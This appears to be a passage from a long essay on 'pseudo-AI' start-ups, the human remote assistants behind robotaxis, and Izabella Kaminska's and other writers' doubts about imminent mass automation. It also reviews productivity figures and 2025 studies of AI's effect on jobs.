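Nate was a shopping app that promised to complete a purchase on any online shop with one tap, using AI to fill in the forms. Its founder, Albert Saniger, raised more than $40 million. In April 2025 the US Justice Department charged him with securities fraud and wire fraud. According to prosecutors, Saniger told investors that the app needed people only in unusual cases. They say that workers in the Philippines and Romania were secretly making the purchases by hand, that the automation rate was "effectively 0%", and that Saniger hid this rate from most of the company's staff.

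If the allegations are true, this is a clear case of pseudo-AI. The prosecutors' case depends on what Saniger told the people who bought shares, not on the use of human workers. A founder who told investors that the automation rate was zero and asked for money to increase it would have been running a legal business, though perhaps a bad one.

Builder.ai, called Engineer.ai until 2019, is a less clear case. It sold custom-built apps and said that AI did much of the work. In August 2019, several current and former employees told The Wall Street Journal that ordinary software produced some of the price and time estimates, and that staff did most of the work by hand. When the company collapsed in May 2025, a more dramatic claim spread online that 700 Indian engineers had been posing as its AI. The Australian literary journal Cordite repeats a version of this claim, describing "hundreds of software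 engineers instructed to mimic the appearance of AI".

Gergely Orosz, who writes the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, asked former employees about this and concluded that it was false. The company did employ hundreds of outside developers, but they wrote customers' apps, and nobody was posing as an AI behind a chat window. A separate team had built real AI tools on top of other companies' language models.

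Builder.ai still depended heavily on human labour, so it deserved a lower valuation than its investors gave it. But it collapsed because of its revenue, which was about a quarter of the roughly $220 million it had told lenders to expect for 2024. People looking for hidden workers would have missed this more ordinary problem in the accounts.

### Remote help for driverless taxis

When a Waymo robotaxi meets something it can't interpret, it sends a question to a remote worker, who looks at the camera feeds and may suggest, for example, a path around an obstruction. Waymo compares this to phoning a friend and says the software controls the car throughout. Other companies have involved people more directly. According to The Irish Times' *Why driverless vehicles just can't quit humans* (2025), Baidu's robotaxis in China launched with remote operators who could take over the driving, and Tesla's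 launched in Austin with "safety monitors" in the passenger seats. The lorry company Aurora had to put an observer back in its cabs. It insisted the observer was not needed for safety, but paying one makes a driverless lorry a less attractive investment.

Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in the safety of autonomous vehicles, says in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* that every company running empty cars on public roads has some form of this human fallback. He thinks the companies play down how much depends on these workers. In *What's the Deal with Robotaxi Remote Assistants?* he criticises the companies for implying, in letters to Senator Edward Markey, that remote staff have no responsibility for safety because the computer is in charge. He points to a preliminary report by federal crash investigators in which a remote worker's mistake contributed to a robotaxi passing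 a stopped school bus. A worker whose wrong answer can contribute to such an incident has a safety role, whatever the company calls the job.

The number of workers per car determines whether the business can make money. Waymo told Markey in February 2026 that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Covering each post day and night takes about four full-time employees, so Waymo employs closer to one assistant for every ten cars. That is still a small fraction of the drivers a taxi fleet of the same size would need.

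The number of people behind an automated system depends on which workers are counted. In November 2023 Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, said that it had one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. The New York Times had just reported that Cruise had about 1.5 operations workers per car. Both figures could be true, since the larger one covers more kinds of work, but an investor who heard only the first would have had a very favourable impression of Cruise's costs.

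Averages also don't show peaks in demand for operators. Naked Capitalism's *Remote-Controlled Self-Driving Cars* (2018) argued that a snowstorm could confuse thousands of cars at once, so a company would need thousands of operators on standby for an event that might never happen. A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 was a fair test of this argument. With the traffic lights out, Waymo cars sent so many requests for confirmation at once that responses were delayed and cars blocked junctions. Waymo suspended the service for a while. The article was right that many cars could need help at once, but it was too pessimistic about the remedy, because a company can also stop its cars for a few hours or program them to request confirmation less often.

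### Temporary support or lasting product?

In most of these cases, the main question is whether the company needs people only until its software improves or will always be selling their work. The Social Science Research Council's *The Rise of ‘Pseudo-AI’*, a summary of Solon's report, quotes Gregory Koberger, a software executive who described the first possibility as "prototyping the AI with human beings". A start-up can find out whether anybody wants its product before it solves the hard technical problem. Koberger admitted that this "doesn't scale, obviously", so the company has a strong reason to replace the people if it succeeds.

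Google's Duplex, which telephones restaurants to book tables, was partway through this process in 2019. Palladium's *You Can't Trust the AI Hype* (2023) says that people were involved in 40 per cent of its calls a year after launch. The underlying figures give about 36 per cent, since a person started 25 per cent of the calls and stepped into 15 per cent of the rest. The article argues that "hybrid outsourcing service" would have been the accurate name, which was probably true at the time.

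The software has improved enormously since then. An AI model can now read a creased receipt or answer messages as a personal assistant, tasks that people were secretly doing in 2016 and 2017. Human workers also began to use AI themselves. In 2023 Veniamin Veselovsky, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and Robert West of the Swiss university EPFL gave Mechanical Turk workers medical abstracts to summarise, and estimated that between 33 and 46 per cent of them had used a language model to do it. Requesters who were paying for human judgement may have been paying extra for a chatbot's answer. Amazon shut Mechanical Turk three years later.

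The argument that this labour will last is that the work changes but does not go away. Panos Ipeirotis, a professor at New York University's business school, told the Financial Times in 2016 that people used to write captions for images, whereas now "computers are writing the caption and humans are checking the caption" (reproduced in NYU Stern's *Professor Panos Ipeirotis shares how the tasks on Mechanical Turk have evolved*, 2016). Tubaro and her colleagues argue that such work is a structural part of making AI, because companies keep applying AI to new tasks that need new examples and checks. Recent evidence comes from Amazon's newer warehouses, where cameras and AI do the scanning that workers once did by hand. The New Statesman (2026) reports that unseen workers in other countries support these systems by watching thousands of products a day go onto shelves.

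Ashley Nunes, then a researcher at MIT, made the argument about taxis. Writing in the Financial Times about Waymo's support staff, he concluded that "driverless will not mean humanless", as quoted by MIT News. In a paper with Kristen Hernandez, he had also estimated that a driverless taxi in San Francisco would cost between $1.58 and $6.01 a mile, against 72 cents for owning a car. FT Alphaville had the paper first, and according to Climateer Investing's *Scoop* (2019), the blog said it had "long held the suspicion" that the economics would not work. The comparison with car ownership is harsher than it looks, since plenty of people take taxis that cost more per mile than their own cars. One Waymo assistant also covers dozens of cars, whereas a conventional taxi needs a driver for every mile.

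Nunes was right that people would remain, but that does not mean the company is selling their labour. For an investor, it matters more whether the human minutes per ride or per receipt keep falling as the company grows. At Waymo they are already low enough that the software is doing the driving. At Nate, if the prosecutors are right, people were doing all the work, and the founder was hiding the one number that would have shown it. Workers have less reason to be reassured that some human labour always remains, because their next job may be on a different product, for a different company, and may last only until that software improves too.

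## The doubts about imminent mass automation

Kaminska rarely, if ever, says outright that machines will not soon replace most workers. Her arguments after 2014 were narrower. She doubted that technology would rescue the businesses of particular companies, mostly Uber, and she thought investors were too easily impressed. Other writers made the general case against imminent mass automation, mainly by pointing out that productivity was growing slowly. Kaminska also wrote about productivity and robots, but to make a point about tax.

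### A gradual change of subject

Her early interest in fast automation lasted a while. The blog Afflictor excerpts an FT essay in which she flies to New York for an inquiry into the future of work and watches *The Internship*, a 2013 comedy about two salesmen who seek work at Google. She wondered whether her goddaughter would ever have a career. She thought technology might bring the two-hour working week of *The Jetsons*, a cartoon set in the future, or an underclass serving a leisured elite. She was still cautious rather than sceptical in June 2014, when she wrote in her essay for Westlake's Nesta book that the age of self-driving cars and self-learning machines could arrive soon if the hype delivered "even half of its predicted potential".

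Kaminska remained interested in displaced workers. When Citi asked whether lost jobs might this time fail to lead to better ones, she highlighted the most radical remedy on the bank's list, a guaranteed income for everyone. She thought it would help society adjust and weaken "winner-takes-all corporates", which is close to what she had wanted in 2012.

Her tone had changed by October 2015, when she suspected that information technology was mostly moving existing goods around. The change probably cannot be dated more precisely. But in March 2017 she was again writing about robots as machines that create wealth, so she did not simply go from believer to sceptic.

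### Cheap drivers and cheap money

Travis Kalanick, who ran Uber, said in 2014 that a ride was expensive because of "the other dude in the car", and that without a driver it would cost less than owning a vehicle. He also said that Uber would not be around much longer unless it got the software for self-driving cars right.

Kaminska thought Uber's low prices had little to do with its software. In her September 2016 post, which Climateer Investing's *The FT's Izabella Kaminska Asks* (2016) quotes at length, she said that ordinary cab firms had access to the same ride-hailing technology, and that Uber undercut them by paying drivers too little, spending investors' money on discounts and leaving drivers with risks that a large company could absorb better. She thought investors overlooked this because they were afraid of missing out.

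She then argued that offering anyone a car at any hour requires one spare driver for every possible passenger at the busiest times, which leaves many drivers waiting at quiet times. That ratio is surely too high, since a driver can take several passengers in turn even in a rush hour, but drivers do wait. Kaminska said that this might suit "unconscious or inanimate spare capacity", but not people who need a secure living.

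She did not spell out what this implies for automation. A machine has to cost less than the person it replaces, and if drivers will wait unpaid in cars they pay for themselves, a company saves less by replacing them. Westlake described something similar across Britain in 2014. Wages had fallen since the financial crisis and employment had recovered, but productivity had barely grown. Ryan Avent of The Economist took this as a sign that British companies were hiring more people at lower wages instead of investing in machines.

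However, cheap labour may only delay automation. If a machine costs $15 an hour to run and gets 10 per cent cheaper every year, an employer who pays $10 an hour has a reason to switch after four years. Automation can also lower wages. Hern suggested in 2013 that workers were already accepting less because they feared being replaced by machines. If so, that fear helps to delay automation by keeping labour cheap.

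### Should robots pay tax?

In 2017 Bill Gates proposed that robots should pay income tax. Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, disagreed, and Kaminska pointed out that FT Alphaville had already called the idea illogical. In the post that Climateer Investing (2017) quotes, she wrote that companies presumably buy robots because they raise productivity, so robots are "wealth creators" and taxing them destroys future wealth.

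The presumption can fail. Suppose a worker costs an employer $23 an hour, of which $3 is payroll tax, and a machine does the same work for $21. The employer saves $2 by switching, but the government loses $3, and the country now spends $21 on machinery to replace $20 worth of labour, with no gain in productivity. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call machines like this "so-so technologies", meaning they are good enough to replace workers but not to make society much richer.

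Kaminska's objection to a robot tax can be consistent with her earlier wish to use the wealth from machines to support people who had lost work. A government can tax land or monopoly profits and pay everyone an income without making each new machine more expensive. Her worry that a tax would discourage robots also suggests that she does not consider them a fantasy.

### Doubts about driverless cars

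Two other reasons for doubt apply to driverless taxis. Supervising the machines costs money, and hype helps companies raise money. Kaminska had also stressed Uber's cost of owning cars. A founder who needs investors has a reason to exaggerate, so it makes sense to discount their predictions. But this isn't evidence that the predictions are false, since founders of companies that succeed need investors too.

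Kalanick was wrong about Uber, which gave up developing its own driverless cars and is still around. Waymo did get the software right. It launched in San Francisco in 2023 and by September 2025 may have had more than a fifth of the city's ride-share market, according to an Economist passage quoted in Climateer Investing's *The economics of self-driving taxis* (2025). That share shows that plenty of people will pay for a robotaxi, but not that using one is cheaper than owning a car. In 2019 FT Alphaville suspected that the economics would not work, partly because of an estimate "at current prices", as quoted in London Reconnections' *Questionable economics of AV taxis*. Such an estimate is a weak guide to the prospects of a technology whose costs may fall.

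### The productivity test

The general argument against imminent mass automation uses output per hour, an economy's total output divided by the hours people work. When a machine takes over some of the work, output per hour rises, because people can produce the same amount in fewer hours or more in the same hours. If machines are replacing workers on a large scale, output per hour should be rising fast.

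Suppose machines took over 47 per cent of all working hours in twenty years, a figure borrowed from Frey and Osborne's estimate of the share of jobs at high risk. The remaining 53 hours in every hundred would then produce what a hundred used to, so output per hour would rise by 89 per cent, or about 3.2 per cent a year. Frey (2025) reports in *AI alone cannot solve the productivity puzzle* that the actual rate in advanced economies over the past decade was about 0.8 per cent, down from roughly 2 per cent in the 1990s.

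People feared machines long before the figures appeared. Harford (2015), in *The myth of the robot job-ocalypse*, quotes a concern published in Time magazine in the first weeks of the Kennedy presidency that new industries no longer hired as many people as they put out of work. Harford saw an "astonishing mismatch" between the fear and the facts. The American writer James Surowiecki, quoted in UnHerd (2017), said people were "afraid of two contradictory futures at once". Corlett (2017), in *‘The rise of the robots’ and ‘productivity pessimism’ can’t both be right*, found both futures in official British documents. The government was preparing for robots in its industrial strategy, while the official economic outlook forecast continued weak growth. A writer in Prospect complained that the robots "aren't taking our jobs fast enough".

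This argument is very strong when applied to the 2010s, but much weaker against people who expected automation to be slow. Kevin Kelly predicted in Wired that machines would replace 70 per cent of today's occupations by the end of the century. Spread over 87 years, that requires output per hour to rise by only about 1.4 per cent a year, which is slower than in the 1990s. Kelly could therefore be right even if productivity growth looked unremarkable until 2100.

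### Why slow growth may be a poor guide

In *Ok Computer*, Avent remembers the productivity objection as a stock reply from economists and journalists whenever somebody worried in print about technology and jobs.

Their best answer is that companies adopt technology late and then all at once. Gwern argues in *'tech economics' directory* that existing companies are so used to building everything out of human workers that they have to be redesigned before they can exploit a machine properly. Until then they do silly things, such as buying software that clicks through screens made for people. Meanwhile the technology keeps improving, and a crisis or a new kind of company can suddenly bring it into wide use. For example, video calls were adequate for most meetings well before 2020, but offices didn't rely on them until the pandemic, when they switched within a few weeks.

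This argument seems plausible, but its supporters can explain away a delay of any length. It would be more convincing if they said which industries should change first, and by when.

Productivity figures can also hide automation that has already happened. *Does Productivity Growth Threaten Employment?* (Autor and Salomons, 2017) lists several reasons why economists expect employment to survive rising productivity, one of which is that workers move from advancing industries to lagging ones. Suppose machines take over the work of ten people in every hundred. If those ten stop working, the other ninety produce what a hundred did, and output per worker rises by 11 per cent. If the ten instead find jobs in which they produce half as much as before, output per worker rises by only 5 per cent, or half a percentage point a year over a decade. A tenth of the workforce would have lost their old jobs,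 but an economist could easily attribute the change in the figures to something else.

So-so technologies have the same effect because they replace workers without raising output much. Free services can also reduce measured output, for example when a company stops paying a translator £100 and gets the translation from a free app instead. And productivity can rise without robots, as when companies in a recession sack their least productive staff.

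### What has happened since

The doubters were right that mass automation would not arrive by the early 2020s. Benanav (2023), in *The revolution will not be brought to you by ChatGPT*, looked back at stories about robots that would deliver parcels, flip burgers and pick strawberries, and said chatbots would not take people's jobs either. Benanav treats the 47 per cent figure as a forecast that that share of jobs would disappear within two decades. Frey and Osborne did not forecast that, and even their rough guess about when the jobs might become automatable runs until 2033.

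The claim that AI could not do the work has held up much worse. It was true of most office work in 2015 and is false of much of it now. AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Kaminska did not commit to the claim, because her objections were mostly about money. But a reader who learned from her Uber posts to treat autonomous machines as a story told to investors would have been badly prepared for how good the machines became.

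An agent that can do a day's work may still not be able to do a whole job. The MIT researcher Neil Thompson discusses this distinction with Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Coming for Tasks Before It Comes for Jobs*, and Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* also predicts that AI will take over many tasks but perhaps not whole jobs. In programming, for example, someone has to decide which program to write and deal with the customer when it breaks. This protects programmers somewhat, but not much if a company needs only one person to do this where it used to employ five.

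In *What will be left for us to work on?*, the computer scientist Narayanan (2026) argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, although future jobs will be radically different. Martin Ford, who has long believed in mass automation, is gloomier. In *AI Is Coming for All of Our Jobs* (In These Times), he expects disruption in virtually every industry and profession. If it destroys jobs everywhere at once, displaced workers cannot do what farm workers did and move to an industry that still needs them.

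The job market as a whole has held up so far. A November 2026 article in Chicago Booth Review tries to explain why AI has not broken it yet.

Layoffs that companies attribute to AI are at best a rough guide to its effect on jobs. A company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, because that sounds better than admitting poor sales. It may also use AI to avoid hiring, which doesn't show up as a layoff. Unemployment figures can miss this effect too, because a graduate who can't find a programming job and works in a café counts as employed.

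Studies of the most exposed occupations look for these subtler effects. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford, uses payroll records covering millions of American workers to compare occupations in which AI can do many of the tasks, such as software development and customer service, with occupations in which it can do few. From late 2022 to July 2025, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by 13 per cent relative to the least exposed, after adjustment for changes affecting whole companies. Older workers in the same occupations did not see a similar decline. The adjustment accounts for the possibility that technology companies were shrinking after hiring too many people in the pandemic, but it does not rule out that they had hired too many junior programmers in particular.

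For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in Denmark, in 11 occupations exposed to AI, about chatbots and matched the answers to official records of pay and hours. Users saved about 3 per cent of their working time on average, but there was no detectable effect on their pay or hours. The estimates were precise enough to rule out an average change of more than 1 per cent in either.

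The two results are compatible, since a company can stop recruiting beginners without changing the pay or hours of its existing staff. Cheaper software could even create programming jobs for a while. Autor and Salomons cite work by the economist James Bessen showing that employment in textiles and steel grew for decades as productivity rose, because lower prices attracted so many new customers. Employment shrank only later. Neither 2025 study can show whether programmers have reached that turning point, because both datasets end before agents could do a day's work.
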